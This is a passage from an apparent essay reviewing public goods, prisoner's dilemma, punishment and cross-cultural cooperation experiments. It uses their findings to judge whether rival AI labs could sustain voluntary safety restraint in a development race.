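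Each student made two decisions. They first chose a contribution without knowing what the other three would give. They then filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might give, in whole tokens from 0 to 20.

A die roll then selected one member of each group. The other three made their ordinary contributions, and the selected member contributed the amount they had written in their table for the average of those three. If the others gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, for example, the selected member gave the amount in the row for 6. Any row could therefore cost a student real money. The students played only once, so purely selfish ones would write 0 in all 21 rows.

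Thirteen of the 44 students (30 percent) were free riders. Another 22 (50 percent) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Six (14 percent) gave more as the others' contributions rose to about half their tokens, then gave less as those contributions rose further. The remaining three followed no common pattern.

Only four students gave exactly as much as the others. Conditional cooperators gave more than the others in 12 percent of their entries, so Fischbacher and colleagues describe their behavior as conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias.

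Later studies have found fairly similar proportions. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, found 55 percent conditional cooperators and 23 percent free riders among 140 students. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, reviewed 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants. On average, about 62 percent were conditional cooperators, roughly a fifth were free riders, and hardly anyone gave generously no matter what the others did.

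Unlike the players in most race models, conditional cooperators hold back when a rival does, even if they would do better by rushing. But they also rush when they expect rivals to, and someone who saw only that choice could not tell them from free riders.

### Why contributions decline

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually fall from round to round. This can happen even in a group with no free riders. Suppose four people each start by giving 8 of their 20 tokens, and then each give 90 percent of the others' average contribution in the previous round. Contributions fall to 7.2 tokens in the second round, 6.5 in the third, and 3.1 by the tenth.

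Real participants match each other less closely than that. The average table in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment is close to a straight line that starts at 0.956 tokens and rises by 0.425 tokens for every token the others give. If everyone followed this line and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, contributions of 8 tokens in the first round would fall to 0.956 + 0.425 × 8 = 4.4 in the second and 2.8 in the third.

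The participants also played ten ordinary rounds, with new groups each time, and predicted the others' contributions in each. The actual decline was slower, for two reasons. First, participants adjusted their predictions gradually, putting a weight of about 0.57 on their own previous prediction and 0.42 on what the others had just given. Second, they gave somewhat more than their tables implied. The last row of this table combines these estimates for a group that starts by giving 8 tokens and expecting 8.

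| Average contribution in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 90% of what the others last gave | 8.0 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Everyone follows the average table exactly | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| The same, with slower expectations and closer matching | 8.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

Contributions in the last row fall by about 0.64 tokens a round, the same as in the experiment. Fischbacher and Gächter also simulated groups of perfect matchers, whose contributions stayed at their initial level. Free riders made little difference until the last few rounds. Most of the decline came from people who were willing to cooperate but gave a little less than they thought others would.

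This arithmetic suggests that voluntary restraint would be hard to sustain even among unselfish labs. If two labs wanted to match each other's safety work in full, but each could see only nine tenths of what the other did, their safety work would follow the first row of the table.

Cooperation doesn't decline in every group. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), an experiment with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, found that some groups settled into lasting cooperation and others into lasting free riding. An average over many groups can hide this difference.

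A rival explanation is that people give at first because they misjudge the game and stop as they learn that giving costs them money. Burton-Chellew and West favor this explanation after examining 237 public goods games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, experimenters controlled what participants could see between rounds. Contributions fell most when participants could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see what others gave. More than half of the participants said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

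Learning cannot be the whole explanation. James Andreoni found in 1988 that when he announced a restart after contributions had fallen, they rose again, even though the players still knew what they had learned. If contributions decline because people learn, an AI lab's experienced executives and lawyers are likely to behave more selfishly than students in the first round of an experiment. If they decline because people match others' contributions imperfectly, a lab that could show its rivals exactly what it was doing might slow or stop the decline.

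### Kindness or confusion

A contribution shows kindness only if the contributor knows that it costs them money. To find out how many contributors know this, Houser and Kurzban (2002, *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*) put each participant in a group where all the other members were computers, and told the participant so. Computers have no use for money, so nobody could contribute out of concern for their welfare.

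*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) used the same idea to challenge the evidence for conditional cooperators. Participants filled in contribution tables for a game with computers and fell into the usual types. Those who misunderstood how to maximize their income tended to cooperate more, and the standard pre-game quiz did not guarantee understanding.

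That experiment was small, but a follow-up with 845 participants in Lausanne had much the same result. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), each participant filled in one table for a group of humans and another for a group of computers that contributed at random. 76 percent were conditional cooperators with humans, and 69 percent were with computers. Across all rows, the average contribution was 6.8 tokens to humans and 6.0 to computers. Only 7 percent cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should.

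These findings weaken the case that most people are conditional cooperators, but they do not show that only 7 percent are. Someone may match other people's contributions out of fairness and also match a computer's out of habit, or because they assume a table with 21 rows should have 21 different answers. Their answers would look the same as those of a confused participant.

If people cooperate only because they are confused about the game, they should stop once the confusion is removed. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which choices would maximize their own income and which would maximize the group's. This had no significant effect on their tables or their contributions.

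In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants extra training and required them to pass a quiz before playing. By their measure, at most 4 percent still misunderstood the game. Participants gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of player types also differed. About 15 to 25 percent still cooperated conditionally with computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been following a social norm.

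Two critical letters followed within months. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that 74 percent of participants in Wang's second experiment got a different question wrong, about whether the contribution that earns a player most in a round depends on what the others contribute. The right answer is no, but participants who said yes may have thought that a generous choice would encourage the others in the same round. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that there was no comparison group with the usual, lighter training, so nobody could tell what effect the extra training had.

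In their *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and his coauthors argued that experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. This is sensible advice for future experiments, but it does not tell us how much confusion there was in earlier ones.

Katuščák and Miklánek's experiment, published in June 2025, goes furthest towards an answer because it also addresses a second problem. Participants who have to fill in a whole table may guess that the experimenter wants to see rising numbers. Katuščák and Miklánek reduced confusion by using groups of two, printing every possible payoff and checking each person's quiz answers. They then let some of the 259 participants opt out of the table by naming a fixed contribution or a range for a random one, while others had to complete it. For comparison, they also had some participants fill in a table whose rows depended on a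 random number unrelated to the partner's contribution.

| Experiment | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 50% | 30% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 55% | 23% |
| Lausanne, human partners | 76% | 10% |
| Lausanne, computer partners | 69% | 17% |
| Prague, partner's contribution, full table required | 65% | 20% |
| Prague, partner's contribution, opting out allowed | 40% | 37% |
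| Prague, random number, full table required | 29% | 24% |
| Prague, random number, opting out allowed | 5% | 36% |

When participants had to complete the table, 29 percent "cooperated" with a random number. Subtracting that from the 65 percent who cooperated with a partner leaves 36 percent, close to the 40 percent found when participants could opt out. By both methods, a little under two fifths of these students really were conditional cooperators.

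The others were not all selfish. When participants could opt out, 19 percent gave a fixed amount whatever their partner did, compared with 2 percent when they could not. About 60 percent of the students still gave something and followed a recognizable pattern of cooperation. But contributing was cheap in this experiment, since each token cost the giver a net 5 Czech crowns and brought the partner 15. More students would presumably have been free riders if contributing had cost more.

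These shares matter for race models because a single reckless developer can win the race. If five labs behaved like five Prague students picked at random, there would be about a 10 percent chance that none of them was a free rider. With the older figure of 20 percent free riders, the chance would be about 33 percent.

### What other people's money is worth

Contribution tables sort people into types but do not measure how much they care about others. To measure that, economists ask people to choose between two ways of dividing money with another person. These choices are harder to misunderstand because each option shows exactly what both people will get.

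Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published a well-known set of these experiments in 2002. In one of them, a participant could give herself and a stranger 400 points each, or take 375 and give the stranger 750. About half of the participants gave up the 25 points, even though this left them with half as many points as the stranger.

Charness and Rabin used many such choices to estimate the share of a person's concern that goes to the other person's payoff. A share of 0 means pure selfishness, and 0.5 means that the other person's money counts as much as one's own. They estimated a share of about 0.42 for people earning more than the other person and close to 0 for people earning less. People also became less generous towards someone who had just treated them badly.

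Applied to labs A and B, these numbers narrowly turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A lab that rushes against a careful rival gets 5 while its rival gets 0. With a share of 0.42 on the rival's payoff, the lab values that outcome at 0.58 × 5 = 2.9, slightly less than the 3 from mutual care. With these payoffs, the share must exceed 0.4 for the lab to prefer mutual care. If the rival rushes, a lab that took care would be behind, so it would put almost no weight on the rival's payoff and would rush as well.

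Averages like these hide large differences between people. Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) had 174 Swiss students make over a hundred choices each and used a statistical model to sort them into groups. Roughly 40 percent were strongly altruistic. They would pay up to about 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when they had more money than that person, and about 19 cents when they had less. Around half were moderately altruistic and would pay about 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The remaining tenth or so disliked being behind so much that they would pay to reduce the other person's earnings. None of the groups was purely selfish.

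This seems to conflict with the 20 to 37 percent of people who free ride in public goods games, but the difference is mostly in how much it costs to help others. In Fischbacher's game, a contributor gives up 50 cents for each dollar the others receive in total. Someone willing to pay at most 15 cents would contribute nothing and look entirely selfish, yet would give up a small profit to prevent a large loss to someone else. So a person who free rides in an experiment would not necessarily ignore a danger to the public.

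In the dilemma between A and B, a player who takes care when the rival does gives up 2 points and the rival gains 3, which is like paying 67 cents to give the rival a dollar. The strongly altruistic students would pay that much, but the moderately altruistic ones would not. A player who takes care when the rival rushes gives up 1 point and the rival gains 4, or only 25 cents per dollar. But this leaves the careful player behind, and even the strong altruists would pay no more than 19 cents per dollar when behind. The strong altruists would therefore play this game as conditional cooperators, taking care if the rival does and rushing if the rival rushes.

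Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi (2022) combined 85 estimates from 26 articles in a meta-analysis of inequality aversion. The estimates use Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model, in which people dislike being either behind or ahead of others. On average, people disliked each dollar they were behind someone else as much as losing about 43 cents, and each dollar they were ahead as much as losing about 29 cents. The average person in this meta-analysis would therefore exploit a careful rival in the dilemma between A and B, because 0.29 is below the tipping point of 0.4.

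Economists agree that people care about others when they are ahead, typically giving the other person's payoff a weight of around 0.3 to 0.4. They disagree about people who are behind. Charness and Rabin found indifference, most of Bruhin's students were slightly kind, and the meta-analysis suggests strong resentment. One reason may be that experimenters often measure resentment by whether people turn down unfair offers, so anger at the person who made the offer could inflate the estimate. The disagreement matters because in some race models the player who is behind is the most tempted to cut safety. If falling behind causes resentment, that player will also feel the most enmity.

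### How much cooperation selfish players can manage

In 2005, Pedro Dal Bó measured how much the prospect of future rounds raises cooperation. Participants played prisoner's dilemmas in which a random draw after each round decided whether the pair would continue. They played several games, each with a new partner. They cooperated about 9 percent of the time in games with no second round, about 27 percent when there was a 50 percent chance of another round, and about 38 percent when the chance was 75 percent.

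The 9 percent is far below Sally's average of 47 percent, probably in part because these participants played against a series of strangers. Much of the generosity people show in a first encounter seems to wear off with experience.

Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette's 2018 survey of such experiments covers more than 150,000 choices by over 2,000 people. People cooperate more as another round becomes more likely, but for cooperation to become common, it must be both an equilibrium and reasonably safe to try. Suppose that labs A and B can each either cooperate until the other defects or defect from the start. If the chance of another round is 50 percent, the lowest at which cooperation can be an equilibrium, A must be certain that B will cooperate before trying it. At 60 percent, A needs to be only 50 percent confident that B will cooperate, and at 75 percent, only 20 percent confident.

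This required confidence predicts behavior well. In a 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette varied both the chance of another round and the reward for mutual cooperation. When cooperation could not be an equilibrium for selfish players, participants cooperated about a tenth of the time, averaged across experienced and inexperienced players. When it was an equilibrium but required more than 50 percent confidence, they cooperated about a fifth of the time. When it required less confidence, they cooperated between just over a third and more than three quarters of the time, depending on the payoffs and the chance of another round.

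Self-interest can therefore explain more cooperation than strangers show in a typical one-shot game. But the conditions favored cooperation because only two people played, each saw exactly what the other had done, and the chance of another round never changed. There are more than two AI labs, they can hide their work, and they may expect the race to end soon.

Anna Dreber, Drew Fudenberg and David Rand (2014) examined whether kinder people cooperate more. They measured kindness by how much money each participant gave to a stranger, then had them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which moves sometimes went wrong by accident. Generous participants cooperated more than others when cooperation was not an equilibrium for selfish players, but generosity made no detectable difference when it was. Kindness may therefore matter most late in an AI race, when AGI is too close for the threat of retaliation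 to work, as in the RAND model.

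## Do people punish defectors, and does it keep others cooperating?

In the experiments described so far, someone who meets a free rider can only keep contributing or stop, and stopping also hurts the other contributors. Peer punishment lets people pay to reduce a particular player's payoff after seeing what that player did. None of the race models above includes this option. If rivals would punish recklessness even when doing so hurt them, those models may underestimate how much restraint is possible.

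### Paying to punish

The standard experiment is in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter 1999; final version 2000). It used the same payoffs as Fischbacher's game, in which each member got 20 tokens and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each member, but it added a second stage to each round.

1. All four players choose their contributions at the same time.
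2. Each player sees what the other three gave and can assign up to ten punishment points to each of them. Every point removes a tenth of what the target earned in the first stage. One point costs the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and the price climbs to 30 tokens for ten.

Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. If each of the three then spends 1 token on one punishment point, the free rider loses 30 percent of their earnings and ends up with 30.8. They would have earned 32 by contributing, so three tokens of punishment are enough to make free riding less profitable than contributing.

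A purely selfish player would not spend any of those tokens on punishing a stranger, because if the free rider behaves better afterwards, the benefit goes to whoever meets him next. In a group that stays together, a selfish player would not punish in the last round either, because there is no later round in which to benefit. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first, as it did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If everyone is selfish and knows that the others are too, the second stage should make no difference.

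Punishment made a large difference to the 112 students in the experiment. They played ten rounds with it and ten without, some in fixed groups and others in groups that changed every round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
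| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the students in fixed groups contributed everything they had. In the last round without it, 53 percent of the same students contributed nothing.

Players mostly punished people who gave less than the rest of their group. In fixed groups, a player who fell at least 14 tokens short of the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points and lost about two thirds of that round's earnings. Most sanctions were milder, averaging just under 2 points, which cost the punisher about 2 tokens. In fixed groups, punished players gave more in the next round in 89 percent of cases, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens.

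Students in changing groups might have punished free riders in the faint hope of meeting them again and finding them more cooperative. To rule this out, Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which nobody could meet the same person twice. Students punished free riders about as heavily as before, including in the final round. *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) repeated the test with 240 students, again never matching anyone twice, and more than four in five punished somebody at least once.

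The motive seems to be anger, as Fehr and Gächter concluded. In a questionnaire for the earlier study, people imagined meeting a group member who had given 2 francs. They rated their anger at 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7 if the others had given between 14 and 18 francs, and at 3.8 if the others had given between 3 and 7.

This is strong evidence against the assumption that players care what others do only because it affects their own payoffs. A minority who are willing to pay for punishment can also make everyone else, including selfish players, contribute out of self-interest. The threat of punishment still worked in the last round, when the threats in RAND's model and other repeated games stop working.

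But punishers in fixed groups responded to how far someone fell below the group's average, and they punished a given shortfall about the same whether that average was high or low. If every lab cut its safety work by the same amount, none would stand out as a target. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) found that groups can even enforce a harmful standard, using a game where contributions wasted the group's money. Some people also punish generous contributors, much more in some societies than in others.

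### Whether punishment pays for itself

Higher contributions do not necessarily leave a group better off, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with punishment earned about 40 percent less than groups without it. Punishment began to raise earnings by the fourth round in groups that kept the same members, and by the ninth in groups whose members changed. By the tenth round, the gains were about 20 percent in the fixed groups and 10 percent in the changing ones.

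This pattern suggests that punishment is costly at first but profitable in long games. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008) by comparing games of 10 and 50 rounds. Over 50 rounds, players who could punish contributed more and earned a lot more than players who could not, according to Bryner in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*. Once free riders knew what to expect, players rarely had to punish anyone. "So punishment just works as a threat", Gächter told Bryner. In the final round, however, players tried free riding or punished others knowing that nobody could respond, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*.

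A similar experiment, reported in Ambrus and Greiner's *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2011), found a much smaller gain. Groups of three Australian students played 50 rounds, contributing either all of their tokens or none in each round. When each token spent on punishment cost the target 3, as in the experiment by Gächter and his coauthors, earnings were only 4 percent higher than without punishment, a difference that could easily be chance. When each token cost the target 6, with no limit on the total loss, earnings were 12 percent higher. Players also punished less when punishment was stronger, because nearly everyone contributed. Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann had already found in 2008 that contributions rose steadily as the damage per token increased from 1 to 4.

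The largest study so far casts doubt on how much damage matters. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, testing 360 combinations on 7,100 participants. Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what people had. But average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. In a second round of experiments, they fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

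The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages, from a 43 percent increase in earnings to a 44 percent cut, depending on the combination of game features. The damage done per coin spent on punishment, which ranged from 1 to 4, was almost useless for predicting whether punishment would raise or lower earnings. Whether players could talk to each other was more than three times as useful a predictor as any other feature. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if players could talk.

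Two differences between the experiments help explain their conflicting results. Alsobay and colleagues did not test a punishment as strong as the one that worked best in Australia. Their participants also gave 73 percent when punishment was impossible, whereas Fehr and Gächter's gave between 19 and 38 percent. Punishment therefore had less free riding to correct in Alsobay's games, and its costs could more easily exceed its gains. It is harder to explain why long games helped Gächter's students, who could not communicate, but helped online players only when they could chat. Intuition is a poor guide to how such games turn out. Alsobay and colleagues asked 553 people, 53 of them academics, to predict the results of new games, and none did better than a simple statistical model.

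### Rivals who strike back

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players never learned who had punished them. A lab or government that punished a rival would usually have to do so openly, and the rival could retaliate. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, points out that most studies reporting a benefit from punishment do not allow retaliation, and that the published literature may favor positive results.

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a third stage in which players could punish whoever had just punished them. Players retaliated for about a quarter of all punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a game with no punishment, where most people free rode.

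Retaliation raises the expected cost of punishing. Suppose one of the three contributors in the earlier example spends 1 token to give the free rider one punishment point. If he retaliates with one point, she loses 2.4 tokens, a tenth of her 24. If the chance of retaliation is one in four, her expected cost rises from 1 token to 1.6, and she still gets only a share of any benefit.

*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) reports an earlier version of the experiment round by round, though with only six fixed groups. These groups gave an average of 8.4 tokens when members could punish and counter-punish, and 3.5 when they could do neither, but in the last round of the punishment game they gave only 2.7. Only 30 percent of targets gave more after being fined, compared with 89 percent in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. In one group, three members gave all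 20 tokens in most rounds while the fourth never gave more than 13, and from the seventh round on the other three cut back sharply. Nikiforakis suspected that the problem would be worse outside the experiment, where free riders are often stronger than the people who might punish them.

His players received new identifying numbers each round, so they could not track each other's behavior over time, as labs can. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which students in Valencia had permanent numbers. Groups that could retaliate against punishers contributed no less than groups in earlier experiments that could not. Contributions and earnings rose when players could attach a message to a punishment saying how much people should give and why. They rose by a similar amount when players who retaliated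 had to write to their target.

This is encouraging, but the comparison without retaliation came from other experiments, not a control group. Permanent numbers have not always helped. Nikiforakis and Dirk Engelmann found that the numbers made people much less willing to punish, apparently because a feud could carry over from one round to the next. In a later experiment with 30 rounds and few limits on who could punish whom, they found no evidence that punishment raised earnings.

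### Punishing the wrong player

Retaliation is a danger even when everyone knows who the free riders are. Ambrus and Greiner also ran a version of their experiment in which each contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing in the public record as no contribution. Players knew about these errors but could not tell which records were wrong.

| | Contribution, out of 20 | Tokens spent punishing | Net earnings |
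|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records, no punishment | 5.6 | none | 22.8 |
| Accurate records, 3 tokens of damage | 12.4 | 0.64 | 23.7 |
| Accurate records, 6 tokens of damage | 17.6 | 0.48 | 25.5 |
| Some false records, no punishment | 4.0 | none | 22.0 |
| Some false records, 3 tokens of damage | 9.6 | 1.45 | 19.1 |
| Some false records, 6 tokens of damage | 16.0 | 0.65 | 23.5 |

The groups in the fifth row would have done better if nobody had contributed or punished, which would have left everyone with 20 tokens. Each token contributed to the project gained the group half a token overall, so the average contribution of 9.6 tokens gained each player 4.8. But each token spent on punishment destroyed four, one from the punisher and three from the target, so spending 1.45 tokens per player on punishment destroyed about 5.8 per player.

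The stronger punishment kept contributions high despite the errors, but its cost used up most of the gain, leaving earnings about the same as with no punishment. The harm from the weaker punishment is a little less certain, because the drop in earnings was statistically significant in regressions but not in a simpler comparison of group averages.

Contributors who lost money to punishment because of false records were less likely to contribute in the next round. False records also made free riders respond less to the weaker punishment, perhaps because they expected to be wrongly punished even if they started contributing.

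When players contribute more often, a larger share of the records showing no contribution are also false. In the groups with the weaker weapon, players contributed about half the time, and about 8 percent of these records were false. With the stronger weapon, they contributed about 80 percent of the time, and about 29 percent were false. If everyone always contributed, every such record would be false, and at least one would appear in 27 percent of rounds in a group of three and 41 percent in a group of five. A group that cooperates well therefore needs to be slower to punish than one that does not.

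Players do not seem to adjust in this way. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni varied the accuracy of players' information and found that people remained very willing to punish even when the information was poor. When it contained substantial error, punishment could not produce high contributions and left groups worse off than they would have been without the option to punish. These games were short, but Ambrus and Greiner's lasted 50 rounds, and earnings under the weaker punishment still did not recover in the second half.

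Labs would probably be misjudged in both directions, since a lab could be blamed for a shortcut it never took but could also hide a real one. Ambrus and Greiner did not test for hidden shortcuts, which would presumably weaken the threat of punishment further by letting some free riders escape.

### Winners don't punish

Punishment could still spread if the people who used it did well. In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak had 104 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a three in four chance of another round after each one. Besides cooperating or defecting, a player could pay 1 unit to make the other lose 4. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who punished least earned the most.

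The correlation alone does not prove that punishing made people poorer. Someone unlucky enough to meet several defectors would earn less and also have more reason to punish. But successful players met defectors too. They tended to defect in return, while less successful players were more likely to pay for punishment and set off mutual retaliation.

Two players have little need for a separate form of punishment, because each can hurt the other by withdrawing cooperation, without harming anyone else. The race models with repeated choices rely on that threat, so they don't need people who will give up some of their own payoff to punish others. Such punishment is more useful with three or more rivals, because a lab that speeds up in response to one reckless competitor also endangers the careful ones.

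### Choosing to live under sanctions

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 participants choose between two communities at the start of each of 30 rounds. Participants played a public goods game in both, but could punish and reward each other in only one. Everyone could see how people in both communities were doing.

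At first only about a third of participants joined the community with sanctions. Contributions there rose to nearly the maximum while contributions in the other community fell towards zero, and people moved until more than 90 percent had joined the one with sanctions. Many former free riders started contributing as soon as they arrived, and some also started punishing.

This "institution" had no court or regulator, and members still punished each other themselves. Unlike the participants in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, they had chosen the rules and could leave, so people who disliked sanctions did not have to stay and fight them. Newcomers also knew what the others expected.

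A community can also pay someone else to punish defectors. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012), participants could fine defectors individually or pay into a fund that did it for them. The fund cost money even when there was nobody to fine. Most participants still preferred the fund when the rules also penalized contributors who did not help pay for punishment. Without such a rule, members can free ride by leaving others to pay for punishment.

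A paid enforcer may lack the anger that drives individuals to punish, but profit can be a worse motive. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) found across nine games and judgment experiments that punishment by outsiders undermines cooperation when the outsiders profit from it. A lab that punished a competitor would nearly always profit, since slowing the competitor would improve its own chance of finishing first, so even a deserved punishment might look like an attack.

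Gürerk and his coauthors' result also depended on limiting the benefits of each community's public good to its own members, so the free riders who stayed outside soon had nothing left to exploit. By contrast, a lab that refused to join a safety agreement would still benefit from the caution of those that did, and might gain a lead as well.

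## How much does cooperation vary between cultures?

Most of the people in the experiments above were students in Europe, North America or Australia. A modeller who uses their behavior to predict a race between American and Chinese labs assumes that people elsewhere behave much the same way. Anthropologists and economists have tested this assumption in more than a hundred countries, and they disagree about how much cooperation varies.

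### Small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. Two people who cared only about money would settle on the smallest possible offer, because even a little is better than nothing. Students' average offer is typically 40 to 45 percent, and they turn down offers of 20 percent about half the time.

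The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the game with the Machiguenga, who practice slash-and-burn farming in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered an average of 26 percent. More than three quarters of their offers were below 30 percent, yet recipients rejected only one.

In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (2005), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, for stakes of at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 percent. They also ran one-shot public goods games with six groups, whose average contributions ranged from 22 percent among the Machiguenga to 65 percent among the Aché of Paraguay. Students at the University of Michigan, playing by the same rules as the Machiguenga, contributed 43 percent.

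No society behaved as purely selfish players would. About a third of the Michigan students and 38 percent of the Machiguenga contributed nothing, but no more than 5 percent did in the other five groups. Free riding therefore seems to be more common among American students than in most of these societies.

People often treated the games like situations they knew from daily life. The Orma, herders in Kenya, named the public goods game after the *harambee*, a village collection to pay for a school or a road, and gave generously. Whale hunters on the Indonesian island of Lamalera, who divide each catch by strict rules, mostly split the money equally or offered more than half. In two New Guinea societies, where accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, people turned down many offers of more than half.

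Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people depended on cooperation outside the family, and by an index of market integration that also reflected settlement size and political complexity. The two rankings together explained 47 percent of the variation in average offers between societies. But individual offers varied mostly within societies, and differences between societies accounted for only about 12 percent of that variation.

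*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) reports a second round of experiments in 15 populations, ten of them new. All 15 played the dictator game, which only three societies had played in the first round. In this game one player divides the money and the other has no say, so fear of rejection can't explain a generous offer. Average offers ranged from 26 to 47 percent. The share of calories that people bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing explained 52 percent of the variation in these averages. After adjusting for age, income and other differences, people in a community that bought all its food offered about 17 percentage points more than people in one that bought none.

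Christians and Muslims offered about 6 points more than other participants in the dictator game and 10 points more in the ultimatum game. This difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for continent, because the few people who followed neither religion lived in only some of the places studied. The evidence on religion is therefore weak. Larger communities were also more willing to punish unfair offers, perhaps because gossip and reputation no longer deter bad behavior once a village grows into a town.

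These results count against the idea that commerce makes people selfish towards strangers. They don't show that markets make people fairer, since fair-minded communities may also find it easier to trade. They also suggest that the widest differences in these studies matter little for an AI race, because American and Chinese engineers all live in market economies.

### Punishing people who contribute

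Cooperation also varies between industrial societies, especially in games where players can punish each other. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and players never learned who had punished them.

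In every city, students punished people who had contributed less than they had, and the severity differed only slightly between cities. Antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contributed as much as the punisher or more, varied more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities students punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders. The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment.

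| City | Average contribution without punishment, out of 20 | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
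| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Without punishment, the first eight cities contributed an average of 8.7 tokens and the last eight 8.5. With punishment, the first eight contributed 15.8 and the last eight 10.0. Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston without punishment, but not with it.

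Antisocial punishment has this effect because it removes the reason to contribute. In this game, a free rider who starts giving 10 tokens loses a net 6, after getting back a share of the project. Receiving two punishment points also costs a player 6 tokens, so giving leaves the player better off if it prevents more than two points. If the others punish contributors as much as free riders, giving doesn't reduce the punishment, and the player ends up 6 tokens worse off.

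Revenge seems to be one motive for antisocial punishment. Students who had lost points in one round did more of it in the next, possibly because they guessed that the high contributors had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues mention several other motives, including a dislike of do-gooders and a wish to come out ahead. Players who want to come out ahead have good reason to punish anyone, because each punishment point they assign puts them 2 tokens further ahead of the target.

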